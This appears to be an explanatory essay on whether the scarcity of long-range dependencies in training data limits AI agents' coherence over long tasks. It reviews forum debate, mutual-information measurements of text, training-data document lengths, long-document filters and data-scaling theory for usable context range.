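# Does the scarcity of long-range patterns in training data limit how long AI agents can stay coherent?

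## The claim and the timescales it involves

Suppose a developer trains an AI model only on fifteen-minute recordings of people working, then asks it to run a project for a year. The recordings show people answering questions, fixing a line of code, and agreeing on a price. None is long enough to show a supplier gradually going bankrupt, or a shortcut taken in March causing trouble in October. The model might handle each fifteen-minute stretch well and still manage the year-long project badly.

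According to the data-limit hypothesis, which generalises this worry, AI models cannot stay coherent over timescales that are rare in their training data. Coherence here means keeping actions consistent with one goal and with earlier work over many steps. If the hypothesis is right, better performance on short tasks will not by itself produce systems that can do long ones, and forecasts of autonomous AI have to account for the supply of training data that covers long timescales as well as computing power.

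### How the models learn

The systems are mostly language models, which read and write text in tokens, each usually a word or part of one. Nearly all the large ones are transformers, networks in which a mechanism called attention lets the computation at each token draw directly on earlier tokens, near or far. Training starts with pretraining, where the model predicts the next token throughout a large body of text and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely.

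An agent is a model that acts in a loop. It issues a command or calls a tool, receives the result, and chooses its next action, until the job ends. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the software around the model the harness. The harness runs the tools, stores notes and controls what the model reads at each step, so how long an agent stays coherent depends on both the model and the harness.

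### A weak form, a strong form and four links

The weak form of the hypothesis, which almost anyone could accept, is that long-range patterns are harder to learn because they are rare. A developer would need more data, more computing or cleverer training to make an agent as skilled over a month as over an hour. The strong form is that this rarity makes agents fail beyond some timescale, however good they become at shorter ones, until the training data includes longer experience. Only the strong form would let a forecaster rule out agents that stay coherent beyond that timescale without such data.

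Either form needs a chain of four claims:

1. Training data contain few long-range dependencies, cases where predicting or acting well now requires something from far back in the sequence.
2. Because such cases are rare, models represent them poorly.
3. Because models represent them poorly, agents act incoherently on long tasks.
4. That incoherence limits how long an agent can usefully work.

This argument can fail in several ways. A pattern can be rare and still easy to learn, like a spelling rule that covers only a few dozen words. An agent with a poor grasp of distant events can use written notes to compensate. Agents might also lose coherence on long tasks for reasons unrelated to training data, in which case the limit would exist but the scarcity of long-range patterns wouldn't explain it.

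For records of agents at work, the first link looks plausible. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) had the same model attempt 300 tasks from each of several open collections built for training agents to use a computer's command line. The average attempt took between about 4 and 16 turns, depending on the collection, where a turn is one exchange between the agent and the computer. In their own collection, which they built to produce long attempts, the average was 52.8 turns. The leading companies may well have unpublished collections with longer attempts.

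*daVinci-Agency* (2026) calls the scarcity of data with real long-range dependencies "the core bottleneck" for long agent tasks. It proposes building such data from the history of software projects, where programmers submit changes as pull requests for colleagues to review, and later requests often extend or repair earlier ones. The researchers linked up to five related requests into a chain, had an agent work through each chain on top of its own earlier code, and kept the good attempts. This produced 239 records, averaging 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls. Further training on these records raised the language model GLM-4.6's score on Toolathlon, a test of tool use, by 47% in relative terms.

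That is decent evidence for the weak form, since a small amount of long data had a large effect. It fits the strong form less well. GLM-4.6 itself produced the 239 records, with a harness guiding it through each stage and a grader rejecting poor attempts, so the model could already manage the long behaviour with some steering before it had trained on any of these examples. Someone defending a ceiling could reasonably reply that 85,000 tokens is far less than a year's work and that the ceiling is higher.

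### Five lengths that come apart

"Long" can refer to at least five things in this debate, and evidence about one often gets used as evidence about another.

| Quantity | What it measures | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | Distance, in tokens, between two parts of a sequence | Where the related facts happen to fall in the record |
| Context window | Largest number of tokens a model can take in at once | The model's design and the hardware that runs it |
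| Episode length | Length of one complete stretch of reward training, from start to final score | The developer's training set-up |
| Task length | Working time a human expert would need | How hard the job is for people |
| Elapsed clock time | Time between start and finish | Computing speed, and waiting for the world to respond |

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has language models run a simulated vending machine, which involves ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each decision is simple, but keeping thousands of them consistent is difficult. According to the news site The Decoder, one run takes about 2,000 interactions, 25 million tokens and five to ten hours of real time.

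Suppose the agent learns early in the run that a supplier delivers late, and needs this fact months later in the simulation. In the full record, the lag is many millions of tokens, more than any of the tested models could take in at once. If the agent wrote the fact in a file and rereads the file before ordering, the relevant lag falls to a few hundred tokens, although the job and the simulated time are unchanged. A model with a larger context window could fit more of the record in view, but a human shopkeeper would still need the same number of hours to do the job. Faster chips would shorten the five to ten hours the run takes without changing the number of tokens. The developer set the length of the training episodes before the run began, and the run lasts two thousand turns whether those episodes had fifty turns or five thousand.

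Simulations add another timescale, simulated time. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) gives an agent ¥100,000 and the calendar year 2026 on an imitation Chinese marketplace, and advances the clock by a number of simulated minutes each time the agent uses a tool. Doubling those minutes would halve the number of actions that fit into the year, so a simulated year of running a business may be a poor measure of tokens or working hours. In *MerchantBench* (2026), which simulates 365 days of online selling, the best combination of model and harness tested ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. This result shows that agents can do much worse than people over a simulated year, but not whether the cause was the number of tokens, the working hours, the simulated time, or something other than length, such as poor judgement about prices.

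Task length needs a careful definition because the best-known measurements use it. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR, which developed the measure, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it describes a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can run by itself, and that agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour maths problems in a row also do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. For the same reason, METR does not count a search for a few facts in ten million words as a long task, because it splits easily into independent pieces. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only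 to someone who knows what has already been tried.

That last example comes closest to what the data-limit hypothesis is about. But a claim that long lags are rare in text does not support a claim about hours of work without a further argument, because a short stretch of text can describe a long process. A history book, for example, can cover a century in a paragraph.

### "The Scale Problem in AI"

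*The Scale Problem in AI*, a 2022 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an early and clear version of the argument. It concerns model-based agents, which learn a model of how the world behaves and plan by using it to predict the results of each possible action. Developers record stretches of experience of a fixed length L and adjust the model until it predicts them well. (The post calls these stretches episodes, though they need not involve a reward.) This procedure does not test the model's accuracy over spans much longer than L. If L is fifteen seconds, the model may learn how objects push each other around, but it probably will not learn how people organise in long-running politics.

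The author suspected that humans have a large advantage here, because evolution shaped human minds through consequences that extend beyond a single lifetime, as far as great-great-grandchildren. The comparison is loose, because selection over generations might explain why people care about their descendants, but it doesn't give them a model of how building projects fall behind schedule.

The post allows substantial exceptions to its claim. One is full observability. If a recording shows everything that matters about the present state *s*, and the model has learned the rule *f* that turns each state into the next, then it can predict the state any number of steps *n* ahead by computing *f*ⁿ(*s*). Short recordings are then enough. This doesn't work for people, because a recording doesn't show all their plans and grudges. A footnote adds that short recordings can miss even simple physics when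 an effect is negligible over L but important over much longer spans. For example, a quantity that grows by 0.01% every fifteen minutes looks constant in any one recording, but over the 35,040 quarter-hours of a year it grows to about thirty-three times its original size.

Another exception is a long process that consists only of familiar short ones, because a model can work out the whole from the parts. A train journey takes hours, but a model can separately learn the rules of the short events within it, such as that passengers move when their vehicle moves.

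The exception that has mattered most since is learning from human descriptions. The author observed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was already fairly good at long-timescale problems because it learned from what people had written about the world rather than from the world directly. Writing drops the moment-to-moment detail and keeps the factors that matter at the timescale under discussion. The author thought the model-based agents of the time could not absorb book knowledge in this way, but expected that later techniques might, which "may eliminate the scale problem". Most of today's agents are language models, so the exception applies to them from the start. It is still unclear whether reading about year-long projects teaches a model to carry one out.

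The author's main guess was that the usable timescale would rise slowly as developers trained on ever longer spans. Recording experience of length L takes time proportional to L, so in the long run the timescale might grow only in proportion to elapsed time. The author allowed for faster growth at first, since recording time was not yet the main constraint. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's latest measurements that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This does not refute the guess, which was about spans of recorded experience, but it shows that the length of job an agent can finish can grow faster than in proportion to elapsed time.

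### Replies in the thread

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that we can't assume ability falls steadily as tasks get longer, because an agent can use the extra time to recover from mistakes, guess and check, or hire someone else to do the work. The reply links to an earlier, longer comment, *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?*, which gives examples. A chess grandmaster may lose a game at blitz speed that they would win at a normal pace. An AI chief executive with mediocre judgement about job candidates can still build a good staff by dismissing bad hires and trying again. These examples are evidence against a simple rule that longer tasks are harder, but they apply less when an early mistake is irreversible or the agent does not notice it.

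The same comment brings up OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2. Gwern wrote that its training horizon was something like one minute, yet it would accept losses in a fight for an item whose benefit came perhaps twenty or thirty minutes later. That horizon was the span over which training gave weight to future reward. OpenAI Five learned by playing whole matches, so its experience did include the late benefits. The example therefore shows that a short reward horizon need not produce short-sighted play, but not that a model can master spans absent from its data.

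Another commenter argued the opposite. A longer job leaves more time for unusual events such as a recession, and an agent trained on short episodes will seldom have failed because of one. Gwern replied that a model trained on centuries of records can draw on crashes that no living trader remembers. The commenter then restated the concern to cover any event too rare in the training data for the agent to judge its likelihood well. This version is close to the data-limit hypothesis, and it replaces duration, the obstacle in the original post, with rarity.

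The longest exchange was about how much an AI could learn from a short recording. One participant argued that even fifteen minutes of video contains traces of slow processes. For example, people walk into an office building because they have jobs, and they have jobs partly because they have families to support. An AI that wanted to influence them within the next fifteen minutes would gain from knowing this. The author asked how the AI was supposed to work out these reasons, and argued that short episodes teach a model only about factors that it can observe and that vary noticeably within the episode. The participant suggested reading human stories, and the two concluded that they might not disagree, since the post had already made an exception for learning from text.

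During that exchange the author separated two timescales that the original argument had treated as one. A model's timescale is the span over which its predictions are accurate. A planner's timescale is how far ahead it looks when it chooses an action. The author called them mostly independent, because a planner can look a year ahead using a model that is reliable for fifteen minutes, though its plans will be bad, or look fifteen minutes ahead using a model that is reliable for years. Scarce data most directly affect the model's timescale. An agent that drops a project halfway may understand very well how such projects go but have had no training that rewarded finishing one.

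Prediction and choice are hard to separate in a language-model agent because one network does both. One commenter recognised the post's idea as the "horizon length" in Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors forecast. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* notes that horizon length acts as a multiplier in that forecast and can change the result a great deal.

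## How much long-range structure training data contain

Researchers usually measure long-range structure with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, in a hypothetical collection of detective stories, chapter one mentions either a knife or a pistol, each in half of the stories, and the last chapter reveals one or the other as the murder weapon. If the two chapters always match, a reader who remembers chapter one knows the weapon, and the mutual information is one bit, the same as the result of a fair coin toss. If they match in 90% of the stories, it falls to 0.53 bits. At 55% it is less than 0.01 bits, and at 50% it is zero, because chapter one doesn't help the reader predict the weapon.

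In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where the entropy H is the uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. In the 90% case, each chapter alone has one bit of uncertainty and the pair has 1.47 bits, so their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1.47 = 0.53 bits.

### Pairs of tokens and blocks of text

Two-point mutual information applies this formula to two single tokens separated by a lag *d*. In ordinary text it falls roughly as a power law, in proportion to *d*^−α. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, counted pairs of characters in C4, a large collection of web pages. The dependence was strong over the first five to ten characters. A weak dependence then continued out to thousands of characters, with α about 0.12, so a tenfold increase in distance reduced the mutual information by only about a quarter. In English Wikipedia the mutual information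 was smaller and seemed to fall more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters.

Bipartite mutual information instead measures how much the first half of a stretch of L tokens reduces uncertainty about the second half. The idea that this quantity grows as a power of L goes back to the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had asked people to guess the next letter of English texts, and concluded that their uncertainty stopped falling once they had seen about 100 letters. As *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) recounts, Hilberg replotted Shannon's data in 1990 with both axes logarithmic. The dozen points lay close to a straight line, and Hilberg conjectured that the entropy of a block of *n* characters grows as the square root of *n*. If that were true, uncertainty about the next letter would keep falling towards zero as the context grew.

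Researchers now mostly test a weaker version, which allows each token a fixed amount *h* of unpredictability that no context can remove. The entropy of a block is then H(n) = hn + An^β, with β between 0 and 1, and the bipartite mutual information is

2H(L/2) − H(L) = A(2^(1−β) − 1)L^β.

The *h* terms cancel, so text could have some irreducible unpredictability and still show power-law growth in the information its two halves share. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) contrasts this with sources that a fixed number of parameters can describe, for which the shared information grows only with the logarithm of the length. For example, a process in which each token depends only on the previous fifty cannot produce power-law growth.

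The bipartite quantity can't be measured directly by counting, because no two long passages are alike. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated it using a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, in place of the true probabilities. The model scored the second half of a passage with and without the first half in view, and the average difference was taken as the shared information. As a check, the paper also compared the score of the true second half with the scores of second halves shuffled in from other passages. Both methods showed shared information growing as a power law over thousands of tokens, in a collection of books from before 1919 and in Wikipedia. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) put the resulting exponents at about 0.57 to 0.76. Chen and colleagues think the true exponents are higher, because a model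 that misses some distant connections underestimates the shared information, and it misses more of them in longer passages.

They also estimated two-point mutual information by counting token pairs, and found the usual power-law decline in both collections. In Wikipedia, they could measure the decline only up to a lag of 256 tokens because Wikipedia has too little long text.

### What pairs of tokens miss

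Chen and colleagues say the two-point measure is a misleading guide to long-range dependence. Their simplest example is a text that repeats one randomly chosen token forever. Any two tokens in it match, however far apart, so the two-point measure is at its maximum at every lag, even though a model could predict every token after the first by copying the previous one. The bipartite measure does not have this problem, because the two halves of this text share exactly one token's worth of information, however long they are.

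Two-point information can also fail to distinguish sequences with different amounts of long-range structure, and this failure matters more for language. Chen and colleagues built two families of sequences from normally distributed numbers, layer by layer, with each layer four times as long as the one below. In the first family, three of every four inputs to a new layer come from independent copies of the layer below and the fourth is fresh noise. In the second, one input comes from the layer below and three are noise. A fixed rule then mixes the inputs so that they become correlated. The two-point information between the most distant numbers falls by the same power law in both families, but the bipartite information grows as a power of length in the first, much as in natural language, and only as the logarithm of length in the second.

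A researcher who looked only at pairs could not tell these families apart. The detective story suggests why. If the ending follows from six clues taken together, no single word in chapter one has to help much in predicting any single word in the last chapter. The rate at which two-point information declines, which people often cite as evidence about long-range structure in text, is therefore weak evidence for or against the data-limit hypothesis.

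### How far back the past stays useful

Lufkin and colleagues extended the block measurements to 131,008 tokens, using 500 digitised library books, 500 long scientific documents and four language models as estimators. The shared information grew as a power of length throughout, with exponents of 0.60 to 0.66 for books and 0.56 to 0.63 for scientific documents. They also measured how much easier a short passage becomes to predict each time the context before it doubles. This gain shrank smoothly, roughly in proportion to context length to the power of −0.3, and never reached zero. The curves for different lengths had the same shape after rescaling, so there was no distance at which the structure of prose changed or ended.

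An exponent of −0.3 means that each doubling of context provides about 81% of the benefit of the previous doubling. But each doubling also adds twice as much text as the previous one, so the benefit per added token falls by about 59% each time. Long-range information in prose is therefore sparse, but it continues as far as anyone has measured. This fits the weak form of the hypothesis, that long spans are harder to learn, better than it fits a ceiling at a particular length.

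Some of this information may reflect only subject and style. Scheibner and colleagues point out that a longer sample makes these easier to identify, so text could become more predictable even if no event on page 3 bears on an event on page 300. Lufkin and colleagues tested whether order matters by cutting the earlier text into chunks of 24, 240 or 2,400 tokens and shuffling all but the nearest chunk. Shuffling made the shared information grow more slowly with length, and the effect was smaller for larger chunks. This suggests that order matters, but shuffled prose is also unfamiliar to a language model, which may itself lower the model's scores.

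These figures also call for caution because they are averages over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict from nearby text. A clause on page 2 of a contract that determines one sentence on page 200 would barely change the average, even if a lot of money depended on that sentence.

Code, which agents spend much of their time writing, also differs from prose. In 228 code repositories, the gain from doubling the context stayed flat up to about 1,000 characters, then declined. In 56 projects written for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, the gain peaked at a few hundred characters. No single power law fitted either dataset, so the regularity found in books can't simply be assumed to hold for agents that write software.

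### How long the documents are

A dependency cannot be longer than the document that contains it, and most documents are short. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) compares typical document lengths across public training collections. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a collection from German academic websites, and *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) describes one made up largely of legal and government material such as court filings and patents. These papers divide text into tokens differently, so only large differences between their counts are meaningful.

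| Material | Length of the median document, in tokens |
|---|---|
| General web pages (Freeburg) | 244 |
| German academic web pages (*RefinedGAW*) | 337 |
| German academic PDFs (*RefinedGAW*) | 1,292 |
| Legal and government documents (*The KL3M Data Project*) | 1,855 |
| Books (Freeburg) | 77,297 |

Median document length makes long text look scarcer than it is, because one long report contains more text than hundreds of short pages. In the German collection, documents of at least 131,072 tokens hold 78 billion tokens, a quarter of the total. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) examined 7.9 million PDFs from the web and found that about 3% of those with any text held half of all the tokens. PDFs of more than fifty pages made up 5% of the files and 54% of the text.

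Some of the scarcity comes from how people collect the data. Common Crawl, the non-profit web archive from which many training sets derive, used to store only the first mebibyte (about a million bytes) of any file. Foppiano, who works there, calculates that this limit truncated 23% of the PDFs, which held 63% of the text, and that standard software can recover little from the fragments. In March 2025 Common Crawl raised the limit to five mebibytes, which would still truncate documents holding 30% of the text in the same files. Some developers avoid this by downloading the originals again.

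Books have almost disappeared from open training sets. According to Freeburg, they made up roughly 15% of The Pile in 2020, 4.5% of the data for Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, and 0.2% of Dolma in 2024. Dolma's successor, Dolma 3, has no books source. Even if a training set includes *Moby-Dick*, a developer who trains on windows of 8,192 tokens will cut it into 35 fragments, so no single training example will connect the start of the voyage to its end.

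Companies may have far more long text than the open collections do. In a quarter of the documents in Tencent's internal training collection, excluding code repositories, researchers at the company found three million documents of at least 128,000 tokens each, or more than 380 billion tokens in total.

A code repository has no natural length as a document. Individual files are often short, but a developer can join them in order of dependency, as Lufkin and colleagues did, to make one long text with real connections across it. Repositories are also the raw material for many agent records. The records in *daVinci-Agency* are already, on average, a little longer than the median book. The project kept its chains of pull requests short because agents succeeded too rarely on longer ones. When developers rely on agents to produce long examples, the agents' present ability limits how long those examples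 can be.

### Long documents without long dependencies

A document's length limits how far its dependencies can reach, but a long document may contain no long-range dependencies. A telephone directory can run to a million tokens without any entry depending on another. The same is true of a dictionary, a volume of conference abstracts, or a web page with ten years of unrelated comments.

In *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026), Jia, Zhou and colleagues at Tencent built a filter to find long documents with distant connections. They had a language model predict each document's tokens twice, once with a short context of about 4,096 tokens and once with all the preceding text. A token is "key" if the full context makes it more than about seven times as probable and its probability then exceeds about 14%. The second condition excludes tokens that remain hard to guess even with the full context.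 A document's score is the share of its tokens that are key.

Only 7.2% of the three million long documents had more than 3% key tokens, and 1.7% had more than 5%. This appears to be strong support for the first link of the hypothesis, but it depends on the choice of cut-offs. A 128,000-token document that just misses the 3% cut-off still contains over 3,500 tokens that distant context makes much easier to predict. The 1.7% is almost 52,000 documents, or at least 6.6 billion tokens, which was more than the team needed for the training run that followed.

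That run gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, six billion tokens of further training, either on documents chosen at random from the same pool or on documents that passed the 5% test. Only the first half of each 128,000-token span was scored, to save computation. The model trained on selected documents did better on tests with long inputs. The largest difference was in recall, where it scored 83.5 with inputs of 128,000 tokens, against 62.8 for random selection. It did no better at combining information from many places or at following a variable through a series of changes. I would not conclude from these results that the filter detects plots and plans.

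It seems mainly to find texts in which a name or figure from much earlier reappears. That would fit an explanation in *Excess entropy in natural language*, which shows that shared information can grow as a power law when texts repeatedly describe the same complicated object.

Jia and colleagues tried cruder filters, selecting documents by how well they compress, by how predictable they are overall, and by whether a language model judged that later fragments depended on earlier ones. None of these beat random selection. The developers of OLMo 3, an open language model, had earlier tried filters based on key tokens and seen no clear advantage over compressibility. Jia and colleagues got the same result when they kept only the middle 60% of scores, which discards the documents with the most key tokens.

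Agent records raise the same problem. *Marathoner* (2026) makes very long agent tasks by joining five randomly chosen software tasks. An agent must work for a long time to finish one, but random choice doesn't ensure that the fourth task depends on anything in the first. The linked pull requests in *daVinci-Agency* are better in this respect. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that training on short records and then on a well-chosen half of the long ones produced more reliable agents than using all the long ones. Agents trained on excessively long records tended to keep working when there was no need.

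### Token lag and time in the world

The distances above are measured in tokens, which are a poor guide to time. A median-length book that covers a century of history has about two tokens for each day. In less than a day, a run of Vending-Bench uses more tokens than 300 such books contain.

Text can describe long periods in few words, so a model can learn some long-term patterns from short passages. For example, "The firm borrowed heavily to expand, and ten years later the debt ruined it" puts a decade between cause and effect but uses fewer than twenty tokens. Text contains a great many dependencies that span years but only a few tokens, and measuring long-range structure by distance in tokens misses all of them.

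But the sentence about the firm leaves out nearly everything its managers dealt with, including the monthly accounts, the warnings that came to nothing, and the decisions about whether a late payment mattered. The writer also chose the details knowing how things turned out. An agent running a firm has to judge which details matter before it knows the outcome, and training on a summary written afterwards gives it little practice at that.

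The gap is easy to see in software, because so much of it is public. *The Conversations Beneath the Code* (2026) argues that public code collections "capture artifacts, not deliberation", meaning that they hold the finished program without most of the discussion and abandoned attempts behind it. Some writing does follow a process as it happens, such as diaries, letters, mailing lists and the dated history of changes to a program. These records can span years, but they leave out most of what happened between entries, and for much ordinary work nobody wrote anything down.

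The hypothesis's first claim, that training data contain few long-range patterns, is therefore much weaker for text than for conduct. Prose has useful structure at every distance up to about 130,000 tokens, and developers can get more of it by filtering data, keeping files whole and adding books back. Step-by-step records of someone pursuing one aim for months, including the decisions that turned out badly, are scarce. Agents can generate their own records, but *The Conversations Beneath the Code* argues that training on them amplifies what models already do without adding anything that experts do. The gains in *daVinci-Agency* suggest that such amplification can still be quite useful.

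## How much data a model needs before it can use distant context

The second link in the argument is that models represent long-range patterns poorly because those patterns are rare. Whether a pattern is too rare to learn depends on how much data there is. For example, if a coin lands heads 51% of the time, 100 tosses are too few to reveal the bias, because chance alone typically moves the share of heads by about five percentage points. Over 2,500 tosses, chance moves it by about one point, and the bias begins to show. A coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time has one-tenth the bias and needs 250,000 tosses, a hundred times as many.

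*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to text. A word 200 tokens back is usually a much weaker clue to the next word than a word two tokens back, so a model needs more text to distinguish the clue from coincidence. The paper's theory gives a formula for how much more text it needs.

### From correlations to a usable range

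Take a lag of *n* tokens and two words, such as "dragon" and "cave". Their correlation at that lag is how often "cave" turns up exactly *n* tokens after "dragon", minus how often it would if the two were unrelated:

C(n) = P(dragon, then cave n tokens later) − P(dragon) × P(cave).

Doing this for every pair in a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens gives a table of 67 million numbers. Cagnetta and colleagues summarise the table by its largest singular value, which measures the strength of the strongest single pattern in it. In the text they studied, this strength fell with lag n roughly as n^(−β), where they measured β by counting.

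A model in training sees only a sample of P tokens. Coincidences in the sample create false correlations of a size proportional to P^(−1/2), just as they do with the coin. The strongest real pattern at lag *n* becomes detectable once it rises above this noise, which happens when

n^(−β) > c × P^(−1/2), where c is a constant.

Solving for P gives the amount of data at which lag *n* becomes usable, P*(n) ∝ n^(2β). Solving for *n* gives the longest lag that a model can use after training on P tokens:

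n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

In TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, β is about 0.88. Doubling the usable range therefore takes about 3.4 times as much data (2^1.76), and extending it tenfold takes about 57 times as much. With the uncertainty of ±0.06 in β, the tenfold extension could take between 44 and 76 times as much.

In this theory, the rarity of long-range patterns limits how far back a model can use context, but that limit grows with the amount of training data, and no lag is permanently out of reach. This is the weak form of the data-limit hypothesis, with an estimate of how much data a given range requires. That amount can still be prohibitive. At the same β, a range a thousand times as long takes about 190,000 times the data, so a developer who has already used most of the suitable text might be unable to extend the range further in practice.

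### What a longer range does for prediction

The usual measure of a language model is its loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The lowest loss that any model could reach with *n* tokens of context is the conditional entropy H_n, which falls as *n* grows. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it approaches its floor as a power law:

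H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ).

If a model can use only the last n*(P) tokens, and uses them well, its loss should be close to the entropy at that range. Putting n*(P) in place of *n* gives

loss − H_∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

The derivation depends heavily on the model using the tokens within its range well. A model might begin to pick up clues from 50 tokens back long before it learned to interpret them, and this slow learning would then slow the fall in loss. If the error within the range falls as P^(−δ), the loss falls with an exponent equal to the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues checked contexts of up to 12 tokens in TinyStories and found that δ was larger at every length. In that setting, models quickly learned to use the tokens within range, and the range itself limited how fast the loss fell.

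### The tests

The researchers trained a separate model from scratch for each amount of data. Most were transformers modeled on OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2, with about 98 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and some followed the design of Meta's Llama. For the second text collection, a set of Wikipedia articles called WikiText, they also trained models with 274 million and 600 million parameters to check that the amount of data, not model size, was limiting the results.

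| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted loss exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Loss exponent fitted to the first eight points of the training results | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The predictions agree well with the fitted exponents. An exponent of 0.185 means that doubling the data closes about 12% of the gap between a model's loss and the floor, and an exponent of 0.141 means it closes about 9%.

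The prediction depends partly on the models, though. Nobody can measure γ by counting, because long contexts almost never repeat, so the researchers estimated it from how the loss of their best-trained models fell over the first 16 positions for TinyStories and only the first three for WikiText. Different kinds of model gave similar values of γ on the same text, which suggests that γ is mainly a property of the text.

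In a more demanding test, the researchers took each context length *n* separately and plotted the loss on predictions made with exactly *n* earlier tokens against the amount of training data. The curves for different lengths were separate, because longer contexts need more data before they help. The researchers then divided the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplied the loss by n^γ, and the curves almost coincided in both collections. This suggests that a model learns to use the hundredth token back in much the same way as the tenth, but needs 57 times as much data to do so.

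Moving β outside its measured range made the curves match visibly worse, except for the Llama-style model on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. At 0.65, a tenfold longer range would take only about 20 times the data. The researchers did not explain this discrepancy, but it suggests that the amount of data needed for a longer range depends partly on the model, even when the text is the same.

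### Artificial languages with a known structure

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) introduced the idea that the range of context a model can use grows with its training data. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, they studied artificial languages whose rules they knew exactly. To generate text, a computer replaces one hidden symbol with two others, then replaces each of those with two more, and so on until the last round produces the visible tokens. It chooses each replacement at random from the *m* possible for that symbol. Neighbouring tokens can share a parent symbol, but distant tokens share only a remote ancestor, and the random choices in between weaken the correlation between them.

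For one of Cagnetta and Wyart's languages, with 32 symbols and eight replacements for each, their theory predicts that a model needs about 340 examples to use one token of context, 22,000 to use three and 1.4 million to use seven. Each further level roughly doubles the reach and multiplies the data needed by the square of the number of replacements, here 64. Transformers trained on this language improved in steps, near the predicted amounts of data. When the researchers shortened the context window, improvement stopped at the step that matched the shorter window, which is good evidence that each step came from using more distant context.

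A learner that only counted how often each whole context occurred would need far more data than this, because the amount would grow exponentially with the length of the context. The transformers needed less because they learned the hidden symbols, which summarise whole groups of tokens. Cagnetta and Wyart also tested the idea on real text, character by character. In Shakespeare's plays β was about 1.4, so doubling the range in characters took about seven times the data.

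The clearest counterexample to the formula also comes from the artificial languages. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with convolutional networks, which apply one small set of learned weights at every position in the sequence. Each additional level of the language multiplied the data needed by *m*² for the transformer but only by *m* for the convolutional network. With four replacements per symbol, those factors are 16 and 4.

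The convolutional network can learn a rule where it is easiest to detect, close to the token it has to predict, and then apply it everywhere. It can therefore identify distant hidden symbols and relate them to the final token, with which they correlate more strongly than the raw tokens do. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed this explanation with a network that kept the local connections but learned separate weights for each position. This network performed about as well as the convolutional network for the first two steps, after which its loss curve had the same shape as the transformer's.

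The convolutional network had an unusual advantage because the researchers had matched its layers to the branching of the language, and natural text provides no similar guide for designing a network. Still, the result shows that the threshold depends on the model as well as the data. A model can learn the same rare pattern from much less data if it can reuse what it has learned from common ones.

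### How far the formula reaches

In the tests on TinyStories and WikiText, even the largest training sets gave a usable range of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Most stories in TinyStories end within 200 tokens anyway. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether the same law governs models trained on trillions of tokens, with context windows of 100,000 tokens or more.

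Correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to a lag of about 32 tokens and a different one beyond it. The researchers used the first, which they estimated from six points, because the usable range in their experiments fell within it. Extending that power law to a lag of 10,000 tokens calls for caution because the slope already changes at about 32 tokens.

The amount of extra data a model needs to use more distant context depends heavily on the slope. When two things are only weakly related, their mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of their correlation, so the exponent α that Scheibner and colleagues measured corresponds to 2β here. With their value for web pages, about 0.12, the formula implies that a tenfold longer range would take about 32% more data, instead of 57 times as much, once a model had enough data to detect the faint correlations at all. This calculation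 is rough because it uses characters where the theory uses tokens, and much of the faint correlation may exist because pages differ in subject and format. Still, it shows that we can't infer much about the next hundred thousand tokens from the first few tens.

The theory also relies on correlations between pairs of tokens, which can miss clues that matter only in combination. Learning to combine such clues could take more data than the formula predicts, or less if the model has already learned to recognise them in shorter texts.

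The amount of data needed also depends on document length. The noise depends on the number of token pairs at a given lag in the training data. The formula approximates this number by the size of the whole collection, which is reasonable at a lag of 20. But if only one token in a hundred has another token 50,000 positions before it in the same document, the collection has to be about a hundred times larger to provide the same number of pairs. A developer could avoid most of that increase by selecting long documents.

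### Loss at distant positions

A more direct way to test models at larger scale is to measure their loss at each position in a long text. A model that can use distant context should predict the 10,000th token better than the 1,000th, because it has more preceding text to draw on.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that loss fell as a power law with a token's position in the context, up to the full window of 1,024 tokens. The model learned short-range information early in training and longer-range correlations only later.

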